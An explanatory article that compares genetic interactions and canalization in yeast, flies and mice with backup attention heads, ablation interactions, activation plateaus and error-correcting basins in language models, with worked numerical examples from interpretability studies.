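Yeast can lose any one of more than 80% of its genes and survive, according to *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models*. Genetic buffering is one reason. *Genetic interaction analysis comes to the diploid human pathogen Candida albicans* describes the visible effect of a single mutation as a composite, because other genes have already modified it. Some pairs of genes are synthetically lethal, meaning that the cell survives losing either one but dies if it loses both.

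Geneticists measure less extreme cases with an interaction score. They express each mutant's fitness, for example the size of its colonies, as a fraction of normal. If two deletions act independently, their fitness values should multiply:

interaction = fitness without A and B − (fitness without A × fitness without B)

Suppose deleting A gives a fitness of 0.8 and deleting B gives 0.7. The expected value for the double mutant is 0.56:

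| Observed fitness without both | Interaction | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0 | The deletions act independently |
| 0.30 | −0.26 | Each gene partly buffers the loss of the other |
| 0 | −0.56 | Synthetic lethality |
| 0.70 | +0.14 | Deleting A does no further harm once B is gone, perhaps because both serve one pathway |

In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (2016), Costanzo and colleagues built more than 23 million double mutants covering nearly all yeast genes. They found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions, together about 4% of the pairs tested. Negative interactions tended to connect genes with related functions.

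Duplicate genes are obvious candidates for negative interactions, but a duplicate can also make a cell more fragile. In the *PARPAL* pairs where one protein depends on the other, deleting one gene impairs both proteins. Deleting the second gene then does little further harm, so the interaction tends to be positive.

Li and colleagues note that theory also predicts that backup between duplicate genes is evolutionarily unstable. Natural selection does little to preserve a gene whose loss does no harm. Similarly, a perfectly dormant backup in a neural network has a gradient of zero, so gradient descent would do nothing to maintain it. This argument does not apply to the backup heads in GPT-2 small, because they also copy names in ordinary text.

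Some buffering shows only when three genes are missing. In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions* (2018), Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues combined each of 182 double mutants with about 1,200 other mutations. They put the matching single mutants through the same screen to subtract any interaction due to only two of the three genes. Among 195,666 triple mutants they found 3,196 negative three-gene interactions, or 1.6%. These were weaker than two-gene interactions, but a genome of 6,000 genes has about 2,000 times as many triples as pairs, and Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that the full three-gene network is about 100 times as large as the two-gene one.

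### An interaction depends on the scale

The interaction score multiplies to get the expected fitness and then subtracts that from the observed fitness, which mixes a multiplicative scale with an additive one. Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025), in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, compare it with a score that divides the observed fitness by the expected one. The two scores always agree on whether an interaction between two genes is positive or negative, but they may disagree when there are three genes.

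Suppose each single mutant has a fitness of 0.8, each double mutant 0.5, and the triple mutant 0.2. After allowing for the three pairwise interactions, the subtracting score is +0.024, a positive interaction, but the dividing score is 0.82, a negative interaction because it is below 1. When Chitra and colleagues switched to the dividing score, 12% of the 7,957 three-gene interactions in the published yeast data changed sign.

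In a transformer, the natural expectation for a logit difference is addition, because the losses from removing two components add up exactly if later components and the normalization divisor stay fixed. Any departure comes from how later computation responds:

excess loss = loss without A and B − loss without A − loss without B

A positive excess means that removing both components does more harm than the separate removals predict, as we would expect from backup. It corresponds to a negative genetic interaction. A negative excess means that the two removals do some of the same damage.

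Converting logits to probabilities or to accuracy can create an excess where there was none. In this made-up example, the model chooses between two answers:

| | Logit difference | Probability of the right answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4.0 | 0.98 | Right |
| A removed | 1.5 | 0.82 | Right |
| B removed | 1.5 | 0.82 | Right |
| Both removed | −1.0 | 0.27 | Wrong |
| Excess loss | 0 | 0.38 | |

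Someone who recorded only the answers would call A and B synthetically lethal, even though neither changes what it does when the other is removed. Conversely, if the four probabilities are 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the losses in probability add exactly, but the excess loss in logits is −0.50.

### How Wang and colleagues found the backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 small by removing the name movers and remeasuring the direct effects of the remaining heads. The backups were the heads that now wrote more strongly towards the right name.

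Gong and colleagues later measured the losses for each group separately and together:

| Heads removed | Sum of the single losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Neither group shows a positive excess by itself. The redundancy appears only when the removed set includes heads from both groups, in which case the joint loss is nearly twice the sum of the individual losses. For random sets of the same size, the losses were roughly additive. Even with all 11 heads removed, the model keeps about half of its intact logit difference of 2.57, so other components also support the right name.

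The method used by Wang and colleagues requires knowing which heads are mainly responsible for the behavior and which answer is correct. It also misses any backup that works by changing a later component, because the backup's direct effect stays small.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, measures total effects on all tokens, so it doesn't need to know the right answer. It still needs a "primary set", the components whose failure the researcher wants to study. For the IOI task this is the three name movers, and the procedure is:

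1. Run the intact model and record the logit and probability of every token.
2. Remove each of the other 141 heads alone and record how the logits change.
3. Remove the whole primary set and record the logits.
4. With the set still removed, remove each of the other heads in turn and record the change from step 3.
5. Rank the heads by how much larger their effect is in step 4 than in step 2.

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the intact model's probabilities:

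size = sum over tokens of [probability × (change in logit − average change)²]

score = size with the primary set removed − size in the intact model

A change that shifts all logits equally has a size of zero, as it should. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and removing a head lowers the first token's logit by 0.1 in the intact model and by 1.0 without the name movers. The sizes are 0.0016 and 0.16, so the score is about 0.158.

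Squaring favours heads that already had a large effect. In this example, growth from 1.0 to 1.1 scores 0.034, while growth from 0 to 0.4 scores 0.026. Gong and colleagues also tried dividing one size by the other instead of subtracting. This ranked the known backups higher, but the ratio becomes unstable when the intact effect is close to zero, as it would be for the most dormant backups.

Their proof that measurements of single components in the intact model cannot identify a perfectly dormant backup uses a very simple network:

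output = base + q + (1 − q) × b

Here q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is missing, and b is the backup's activation. A second component, n, is active but does not appear in the formula at all:

| | Backup b | Irrelevant component n |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in the intact model | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient in the intact model | 0 | 0 |
| Loss when removed from the intact model | 0 | 0 |
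| Loss when removed after the primary set | 1 | 0 |

Only the last row differs, and measuring it requires removing the primary set first.

The change in a head's effect between steps 2 and 4 is exactly the sum of all the head's interactions with the removed set. If the set contains A and B, the change for head u is its interaction with A, plus its interaction with B, plus the three-way interaction that appears only when all three are removed. The method measures only this total. Terms with opposite signs can cancel, so a head with a low score may still interact with each member of the set.

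### How well the method finds known backups

AUC is the usual name for the chance that a ranking places a known backup above another head, and random ordering gives 0.5.

| Ranking of the heads | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best of the gradient methods on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Co-activation with the name movers in the intact model | 0.93 |
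| Growth in ablation effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Attention to the right name in the intact model | 0.96 |
| Growth in direct effect | 0.971 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. Many heads have a large effect after the name movers are removed because they already had one before, and subtracting the intact effect lowers their ranking. The same comparison raised the best gradient method's score from 0.665 to 0.938, so gradients can do nearly as well when computed in both states.

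The ranking is less reliable for choosing a short list of heads than its AUC of 0.941 suggests. Only four of the top eight heads were known backups, and six of the top 20. Some of the others may be real compensators that Wang and colleagues did not label, but we can't determine this from the AUC.

Growth in direct effect scores best partly because Wang and colleagues used it to choose the labels. To avoid this circularity, Gong and colleagues made a second list without removing any components. They took heads that attend to the right name and have weights suited to copying it, and kept the five that contributed little in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list, against 0.444 for intact ablation. Intact ablation's low score is less informative than it looks, because the heads were selected for contributing little in the intact model.

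The table also shows that someone who knew what to look for could have found these backups in the intact model. They tend to have large outputs on the same prompts as the name movers, and they attend to the same name. This is consistent with the proof, which covers measurements of one component's activation, gradient and ablation effect, but not its similarity to other components. Showing that a similar head actually takes over still requires removing the primary set.

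### Wrong sets and frozen heads

The backups could also rank highly simply because damaging the model in general has this effect. Gong and colleagues tested this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, total change in the output, and average depth. Using these as the primary set gave average AUCs of 0.397 and 0.405 on two new sets of prompts. Removing the heads that reduce attention to the repeated name gave 0.688, perhaps because these heads normally control what the name movers copy.

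The primary set doesn't have to be complete. One name mover alone gave an AUC of 0.94, and two gave 0.97. But adding unrelated heads to the correct three lowered the AUC to 0.92 with one added and 0.74 with four. A small set of heads identified with confidence is therefore a better starting point than a set of every plausible head.

Growth in a head's effect doesn't prove that its response reduced the damage. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held eight other heads at their intact outputs, so that they could not respond:

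| Eight heads held fixed | Further loss in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Known backups | 0.57 |
| Top eight by growth in ablation effect | 0.90 |
| Top eight by ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.03 |
| Random heads | 0.27 ± 0.37 |
| Top eight by growth in direct effect | 1.62 |
| Top eight by co-activation | 1.97 |

The known backups' response therefore contributed about 0.57, although their combined direct effect had grown by 1.11. Later heads may have partly compensated for the freeze.

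A set of heads can produce a larger loss without being a better list of backups, because it can include heads that compensate in other ways. The heads chosen by growth in direct effect repeatedly included L10H7, the copy-suppression head. This head compensates by suppressing the correct name less, and holding it fixed prevents that, but it isn't a backup. Whether a search should include such a head depends on whether the researcher wants to find all compensating heads or only those that take over the removed heads' role.

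Gong and colleagues also reduced the name movers' output in steps, which is close to the experiment that would distinguish gradual backup from backup with a threshold:

| Name mover output removed | Size of the backups' output, relative to intact | Extra loss from removing a backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 1.077 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 1.150 | 0.104 |

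Each quarter adds nearly the same amount. This is fairly strong evidence against a shared threshold, and it supports the view in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that these heads are already sensitive to the name movers in the intact model. It isn't conclusive for individual heads, because eight heads with different thresholds could give a smooth average. The normalization divisor was also not held fixed.

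### Beyond the IOI backups

Finding the backups should also make the circuit a better description of the model. Gong and colleagues compared how much the full model and a circuit each lose when the name movers are removed, and called the difference the circuit's incompleteness. Adding the top eight heads reduced it from 0.474 to 0.236, compared with 0.300 for the circuit with the known backups. But adding eight heads chosen by their effect after the removal reduced it further, to 0.181, even though on average only one of them was a known backup. A circuit can therefore match the model's total response to the removal without containing the right heads.

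Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. In GPT-2 small, researchers removed four kinds of heads on three prompt forms each, and checked whether freezing higher-scoring heads did more damage. The rank correlation between score and damage was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123.

They also tested induction in eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama 3.1 8B. After removing the four strongest induction heads, they compared ways of choosing ten more to remove. Removing the ten with the highest conditional co-ablation scores did more damage than removing random heads in all eight models. It did more damage than removing the next ten induction heads in five models, and more than removing the ten heads with the largest individual ablation effects in five. Averaged across model families, the best gradient method on the intact model did slightly better than conditional co-ablation.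 Perhaps the additional induction heads are already active in the intact model, so simpler methods can find them.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

When a group of components is small enough, researchers can test every subset instead of choosing which sets to remove. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, took groups of 12 MLP neurons in small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each. A demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire motivated the study. In it, removing 18 neurons from a larger Qwen model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba".

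The main experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the values they take when the model is asked only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the answer to the first step. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect.

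A few neurons were usually enough to change the answer. The smallest subset that did so had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

Simple addition can explain this without backup. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the logit difference by 0.5. If the intact difference is 2.8, any six neurons are enough, so the 12 can be split into two sufficient sets. If it is 3.2, seven are needed, and any two sets of seven out of 12 must overlap. The measurements fit this explanation quite well. Separate sufficient subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a logit difference below 4, compared with 4 of the 13 above it, although Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data. Adding up the neurons' individual effects and scaling the total down by about a fifth predicted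 most of the variation between subsets, and only about 1% of pairs interacted clearly.

Such neurons may still sometimes compensate for each other despite this result. Half of each group was chosen for having the largest measured effects and the rest using a gradient estimate, and neither method would select a completely dormant backup.

### Overlap and backup have opposite signs

Researchers use "redundancy" for two patterns that change the effect of joint removal in opposite directions. If two components back each other up, removing both does more damage than the sum of the separate removals. Removing both does less damage than that sum when their effects overlap, because the first removal already does much of the second one's damage.

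*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports the second pattern. The components were sparse autoencoder features in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. A companion study had found that ablating two features from the same biological pathway typically had 0.74 times the summed effect of ablating each alone. For eight sets of three features, the ratio was about 0.59. Of 5,000 measured effects on later features, 94.1% were smaller than the sum of the separate effects and seven were larger.

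By the usual logic of synthetic lethality, this result is evidence against the tested features backing each other up, although a word in the paper's title suggests that they do. The result is closer to the positive interactions between yeast genes in the same pathway.

The falling ratio doesn't establish Kendiukhov's further conclusion that redundancy deepens as more features are removed. Suppose three features each have an effect of 1. A ratio of 0.74 gives each pair a joint effect of 1.48, which is 0.52 less than the sum of their separate effects. Subtracting this overlap for each of the three pairs from the total of 3 leaves 1.44, a ratio of 0.48. Pairwise overlaps alone would therefore lower the ratio below the observed 0.59. Showing a three-way interaction requires correcting for the pairwise ones, as Kuzmin and colleagues did for their triple mutants.

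### Searching for a second circuit

Another approach is to remove a whole circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) does this for animacy, the distinction between living agents and inanimate things. It tests whether four models prefer a person after "The bridge was inspected by the" and a thing after "The bridge was flooded by the".

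Researchers ranked connections between components with a gradient method and took the smallest circuit that restored at least 85% of the difference between the two prompts. After deleting this circuit and repeating the search, they found no replacement that restored even 0.1%. When they deleted only the 20 highest-ranked connections, the best replacement restored between 1.6% and 5.6%.

This is good evidence that the method finds no second compact circuit, but weaker evidence about whether individual components have backups. Corrupting those 20 connections left the whole model with only 1.4% to 5.6% of the difference, so a second search had little to find. One of the most important connections ran from the input to the first MLP layer. A later head that could replace another might still need information from that layer, in which case corrupting the connection would disable both heads.

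Punzo and colleagues also corrupted the connections by replacing their values with those from the other prompt. Like swapping names in the IOI task, this might not activate a backup that responds to a missing signal. They note that redundancy could still be spread over many connections. A better test for backup would remove one late component at a time and leave intact the information its possible substitutes need.

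### Choosing which sets to test

The number of possible sets rises quickly. For the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the counts are:

| Test | Sets to remove |
|---|---|
| Each head alone | 144 |
| All pairs | 10,296 |
| All triples | 487,344 |
| Every subset | About 2 × 10⁴³ |
| Conditional co-ablation with three primary heads | 283 |

Gong and colleagues scored all the heads of Llama 3.1 8B in six minutes on one GPU, using 48 prompts. At the same speed, testing every pair of its 1,024 heads would take about a day, and every triple about a year. Testing all pairs is therefore realistic for the heads of a model this size, but not for its hundreds of thousands of neurons.

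Removing components in pairs may often be enough. When Gong and colleagues added up only the pairwise interactions between each candidate and the name movers, the AUC was 0.927, almost as high as when they included all the higher-order interactions. That calculation took 567 runs, about twice as many as conditional co-ablation. Testing pairs would miss a backup that responds only after several components have failed together. To find such a backup, the researcher has to remove the likely group first.

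Shapley values offer a way to include every subset without choosing a primary set. The Shapley value, from game theory, is a component's average contribution when components join the network one at a time in every possible order. An exact calculation needs all the subsets, so researchers have to sample for anything much larger than the groups that Yavuz tested. The averaging also hides the distinction that matters here:

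| Arrangement | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Excess loss | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Effects add | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Shapley values help catch redundant components that single ablations miss, since the components in the first row no longer score zero. But they can't show that the components are redundant. They also can't distinguish a main component from a dormant backup that fully replaces it, because all the losses are the same whichever one is active in the intact model.

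Random sets of the same size and depth are the most common control for these tests, but they only rule out the possibility that removing any such set would have the same effect. In another of Yavuz's experiments, zeroing 12 selected neurons lowered the logit difference on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. Replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also did almost nothing, so the neurons were supplying a nearly constant signal rather than information about a particular city. A study of backup therefore needs to test random sets, replacement values from comparable prompts, and incorrect primary sets whose removal does similar damage.

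Testing many sets also makes some excess losses look large by chance. A researcher who screens all 10,296 pairs and reports those with the largest excess losses should remeasure them on new prompts, on the logit scale, before calling either component a backup.

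## Finding the range in which edits change nothing

Sometimes an edit has no visible effect because it is too small. Later layers of a language model often barely respond to small changes in an early activation, then respond sharply once the change passes a certain size. Biologists call a similar pattern in developing embryos canalization. In either field, someone who tests only one size of disturbance can misjudge what the disturbed part does.

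### Canalization

*Genotype by environment interaction and breeding for robustness in livestock* quotes Waddington's 1942 thesis that natural selection adjusts development to bring about "one definite end-result regardless of minor variations in conditions". Nanjundiah (2010) explains his reasoning in *C H Waddington, Canalisation and Genetic Assimilation*. Wild populations vary a lot genetically, yet their members look much the same, so Waddington concluded that some genes mask the effects of others. The usual form of a species tends to survive best, so selection favours any gene that steers development back towards it.

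Waddington later tested the idea by exposing fruit flies to heat or ether vapour early in development. The shock does not cause mutations, but a few survivors looked slightly like known mutants. Some, for example, had the beginnings of a second pair of wings. Waddington bred from the most extreme flies and shocked their offspring, then repeated the process. After about 15 generations, the flies grew four wings without any shock. The result was the same when he bred only from unshocked siblings of the flies that had responded best, so that none of the flies' direct ancestors had been shocked.

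Waddington argued that the flies had always carried cryptic variation in genes that affect the wings, and that the shock was strong enough to expose it to selection. Canalization therefore holds only over a certain range of disturbances, and differences between individuals should grow outside that range. *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* gives an example in mice. Normal mice almost always have 18 or 19 of a certain kind of whisker on each side of the snout, while mice with the *Tabby* mutation have anywhere from 12 to 20.

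Biologists still disagree about what makes development robust. *A model of developmental canalization, applied to human cranial form* describes two explanations. Some researchers look for particular genes that buffer development, while others think robustness follows from how development works in general.

### A curve that needs no buffer

*Developmental nonlinearity drives phenotypic robustness* (Green, Fish and colleagues, 2017) gives good evidence for the second explanation in one case. The researchers studied *Fgf8*, a gene for a signalling protein that helps shape the face. They combined two sets of mutations to breed mice with nine genotypes, whose average *Fgf8* activity ranged from 14% to 110% of normal, and measured the shape of the face in embryos and newborns.

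The amount of *Fgf8* made little difference to the average mouse face as long as its activity stayed above about 40% of normal. Below that, small reductions changed the face a lot, and mice with the same genotype differed more from each other.

A curved relation between gene activity and shape can explain both results. Mice with the same genotype always differ a little in gene activity, and the slope of the curve determines how much this matters:

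spread in shape ≈ slope of the curve × spread in gene activity

For the embryos, the fitted curve is roughly:

shape score = 0.018 − 0.146 × e^(−5.3 × activity)

If activity varies by 0.05 between individuals at every level (a made-up figure), the curve gives:

| Average activity, relative to normal | Slope | Resulting spread in shape score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.011 | 0.0006 |
| 0.4 | 0.093 | 0.0046 |
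| 0.2 | 0.267 | 0.0134 |

The same variation in *Fgf8* has about 24 times as much effect at 20% activity as at 80%. Nothing has to detect the loss of *Fgf8* or make up for it.

Green and colleagues also looked for signs that a buffer had failed in the low-activity mice. A failed buffer should make gene activity vary more between individuals, but they found no such increase. Known targets of *Fgf8* respond along a similar curve, so the flat region may arise partway along the pathway. A few genes may also change their activity to compensate for the loss, but the evidence was weak and Green and colleagues left the question open.

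An ordinary deletion study would have missed the curve that describes how the face depends on *Fgf8*. Mice without any *Fgf8* die, and mice with 60% of the normal level look almost unaffected, so neither comparison alone is enough to show it.

Whether a response looks flat also depends on what is measured. *Precise modulation of transcription factor levels identifies features underlying dosage sensitivity* reports the effects of graded reductions in SOX9, a protein that regulates other genes, in human facial progenitor cells. Most DNA elements that depend on SOX9 hardly responded to small decreases, but those that it regulates directly and primarily were more sensitive.

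### Rotating an activation

The equivalent experiment in a language model changes an activation by increasing amounts and records how later layers respond. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, do this by rotating the residual stream towards a chosen direction:

edited activation = cos(angle) × original + sin(angle) × length of original × direction

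The direction has length 1 and is at right angles to the original activation. The edited activation therefore keeps its length at every angle, and any response comes from the change of direction. At 0° the activation is intact, and at 90° none of the original remains. The procedure is:

1. Take the residual stream at an early layer, such as layer 2, at the last token of a prompt.
2. Rotate it in steps, and run the rest of the model at each step.
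3. At the second-to-last layer, measure the distance between the edited stream and the intact one.
4. Repeat this on other prompts (the study used 30) and take the median distance at each angle.
5. Find the smallest angle at which the distance passes a threshold.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the last result the plateau-breaking angle. They test directions in pairs and set each pair's threshold at half the largest response to the less responsive direction. A single threshold for all directions failed because sensitivities differed by a factor of up to about 70 on one measure, so some directions never reached the threshold and others crossed it almost immediately.

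Any rising curve, even a straight line, crosses such a threshold somewhere, so a plateau-breaking angle does not show that there is a plateau. The researcher also has to check that the curve starts out flat.

Heimersheim and Mendel first reported activation plateaus in GPT-2 in 2024, in an *Interim research report*. Later that year, in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues found them in other models by moving in a straight line from one prompt's activation to another's. In one pair, the first prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very", and the second ended in "in" instead of "very". The output hardly changed at first, jumped partway along, and then hardly changed again. In another pair, with prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly steady rate. Janiak and colleagues interpret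 this as the first pair lying in two stable regions and the second pair lying in one.

They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in Qwen2 and OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while untrained models responded almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. However, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B with their rotation test, so the exception may depend on the model version or the method.

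A network can change internally while its output stays flat. In one Qwen2 model, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign along a path that seemed to cross only one boundary between stable regions. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* likewise found that individual neurons in later layers respond roughly in proportion to the size of an edit.

### Concept directions and their mixtures

Models are more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others, which may be evidence about how they store information. According to a common hypothesis called superposition, a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap slightly, so each active feature also produces faint traces of others. To compute reliably, the model would need to suppress these traces while still responding to active features. Ferreira da Silva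 and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction. If models do this, a change along one feature's direction should have more effect than an equally large change split between two features.

They tested this by rotating activations towards mixtures of two directions, A and B, and fitting the points where the plateau ends to a superellipse:

(amount along A ÷ amount needed for A alone)^p + (amount along B ÷ amount needed for B alone)^p = 1

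The amounts are sines of angles, and p is the superellipse exponent. If p is 2, the model responds only to the overall size of a change, after allowing for how sensitive it is to each direction. If p is larger, mixtures need to be larger than single directions before the plateau ends. For an equal mixture of two directions that are equally effective alone, the formula gives:

| Exponent p | Amount needed along each direction, relative to that direction alone | Overall size of the mixture, relative to one direction |
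|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 1.00 |
| 2.3 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 3 | 79% | 1.12 |
| Infinite | 100% | 1.41 |

To find directions for concepts, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim averaged the difference in activation between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They used 33 concepts, including gender, sentiment, natural languages and programming languages. As a control, they averaged the differences between randomly paired prompts.

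| Kind of direction | Median exponent |
|---|---|
| Concepts | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.19 |
| Directions optimized for a large downstream response | 2.16 |
| Differences between random prompts | 2.02 |
| Random directions | 2.02 |
| Directions in which activations vary most | 1.97 |

The result for concept directions held in six models from different families, with median exponents between 2.11 and 2.50 across all the variations tested. As the researchers rotated the concept directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily to about 2.

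This is strong evidence that models treat these directions differently, but the difference is small. An exponent of 2.3 means an equal mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a single direction. The true exponent could be higher, because the concept directions are only estimates of whatever features the model uses. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions that only partly matched them (cosine similarity of about 0.8).

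However, a direction with a high exponent is not necessarily a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Basins around natural activations

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) extended the rotation to a full circle. The researchers passed every point on the circle through a block of layers and measured how fast the output moved as the angle changed. In regions where the output moves slowly, which they call basins, the layers bring nearby activations closer together, relative to the rest of the circle. Where the output moves quickly, the layers push nearby activations apart.

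They compared natural activations, taken from real text, with synthetic ones. The most realistic synthetic activations were random draws with the same average and correlations between coordinates as the natural ones. In Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, both kinds lay in basins. But a region of fast movement usually separated two natural activations on a circle through both, while two synthetic activations tended to share a basin. The height of this barrier distinguished natural pairs from synthetic pairs with an AUC between 0.938 and 0.996.

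*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that activations built from sparse autoencoder features did not have plateaus around them like those around real activations. An edit that makes an activation unnatural may therefore change how large a further edit can be before it affects the model's output.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest that steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another. To test this in Llama 3.1 8B, they subtracted the average activation on English Wikipedia text from the average on Chinese text, and used the difference as a steering direction. They found two basins along this direction, one in which the model's next token was English and one in which it was Chinese.

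If this is right, steering can fail by stopping short of the second basin or going past it. They therefore adjusted the strength for each token so that the activation landed at the slowest-moving point of the next basin. They compared this with fixed strengths, and with an "oracle" that tried many strengths and kept the best one for each token. The figures are percentages of 10,000 next tokens, and the remainder were tokens such as punctuation that belong to no particular language:

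| Steering strength | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, web text | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 17.2 | 18.7 | 59.2 | 58.6 |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 11.2 | 8.2 | 68.1 | 74.8 |
| Adjusted to reach the basin | 10.6 | 6.6 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| Oracle | 4.4 | 3.9 | 79.1 | 82.4 |

Aiming for the basin worked better than the tuned fixed strength, though only slightly better on Wikipedia. The test included no other method that adjusts the strength for each token, so some of the gain might come from the adjustment and not from the basins. The boundary between the basins matches the point where the output changes language, which is more convincing evidence than the gain.

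### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Models can also tolerate damage to the prompt. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied this in five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and in small attention-only transformers trained only on uncorrupted number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The larger of these small transformers still gave the right next number about half the time when 40% of the numbers were corrupted.

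Garg and Beck ran the corrupted prompts and restored clean activations at one position at a time. In the first layer of the 10-layer model, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect as restoring an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring an uncorrupted position had more effect, and in the late layers nearly all the effect came from restoring the position that predicts the answer. The large models showed the same general shift. The effect of the corruption therefore moves away from the corrupted words as later positions take in information from them.

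They also moved the final position's activation in steps from its clean value to its corrupted one and compared the change in output with a straight-line prediction. The response stayed close to the line when the model recovered but departed from it much more when the model failed, and this difference grew with each step. As with *Fgf8*, the failures were associated with the part of the range where the response curves.

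The word "restoration" may overstate these results. When the small models succeeded, the final position's activation had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 to its clean value at every layer. When they failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. The successful activations had mostly stayed close to normal, rather than moving away and returning. A sequence with several numbers missing may also still contain enough information to determine the next number.

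Removing heads from any one layer of the 10-layer model, even all eight, hardly reduced its accuracy on corrupted prompts. Garg and Beck conclude that recovery does not depend on particular heads within a layer. But heads in other layers could have made up for the loss, so the test does not rule out specialized heads. Garg and Beck also treat recovery from a corrupted prompt and self-repair after an ablation as separate problems.

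### Why a plateau is not proof of error correction

*Mechanisms of gap gene expression canalization in the Drosophila blastoderm* interprets Waddington's picture of a ball rolling back to the valley floor as error correction. In the flat range of the *Fgf8* curve, however, the face hardly depends on the gene's activity, so nothing has to return that activity to normal. A plateau in a language model could come from either error correction or this kind of insensitivity.

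The softmax function in attention may produce a flat range without any correction by later layers. Shinkle points out that once an attention score is well below the others, lowering it further hardly changes the weights. With two positions and equal scores, lowering one score by 4 reduces its weight from 50% to 1.8%, and lowering it by another 4 changes the weight by less than 2 percentage points. Finlayson and colleagues think that the plateaus they study come mainly from MLP layers, but MLP neurons can have flat ranges too.

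The residual stream provides a partial test of whether later layers cancelled an edit, because the edit stays in the stream unless they do. Suppose the stream has length 10 at the edited layer and 300 at the layer where the researcher measures the response. If an edit of size 2 leaves a difference of 2 at the later layer, the layers in between may not have responded to it, although the difference is now less than 1% of the stream's length. If the difference has shrunk to 0.5, those layers must have cancelled part of the edit. A curve that shows only the response relative to its maximum would look flat in both cases.

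Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider other explanations. Plateaus could reflect a general robustness that models learn in training. Alternatively, natural activations may lie on a curved surface, and later layers may move slightly displaced activations back onto it without treating any feature's direction specially. In either case, their finding that concept directions differ from controls would stand, but it would not show that correcting interference between features makes the plateau flat.

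### Choosing the size of an edit

A made-up example shows how easily a single test can mislead. The responses are percentages of the largest response to the concept direction:

| Rotation | Size of the change, relative to the activation | Response to a concept direction | Response to a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 9% | 1 | 1 |
| 15° | 26% | 4 | 2 |
| 30° | 52% | 60 | 8 |
| 45° | 77% | 85 | 40 |
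| 90° | 141% | 100 | 95 |

At 5° neither direction seems to matter, and at 90° both do. Only the angles in between show that the model is more sensitive to the concept direction than to the other. A small edit inside the plateau therefore doesn't reveal a direction's role, and neither does a gradient, because it measures the response to an extremely small edit. A very large edit removes so much of the original activation that it would disrupt the model along almost any direction, so it is weak evidence of what a particular direction does in normal use.

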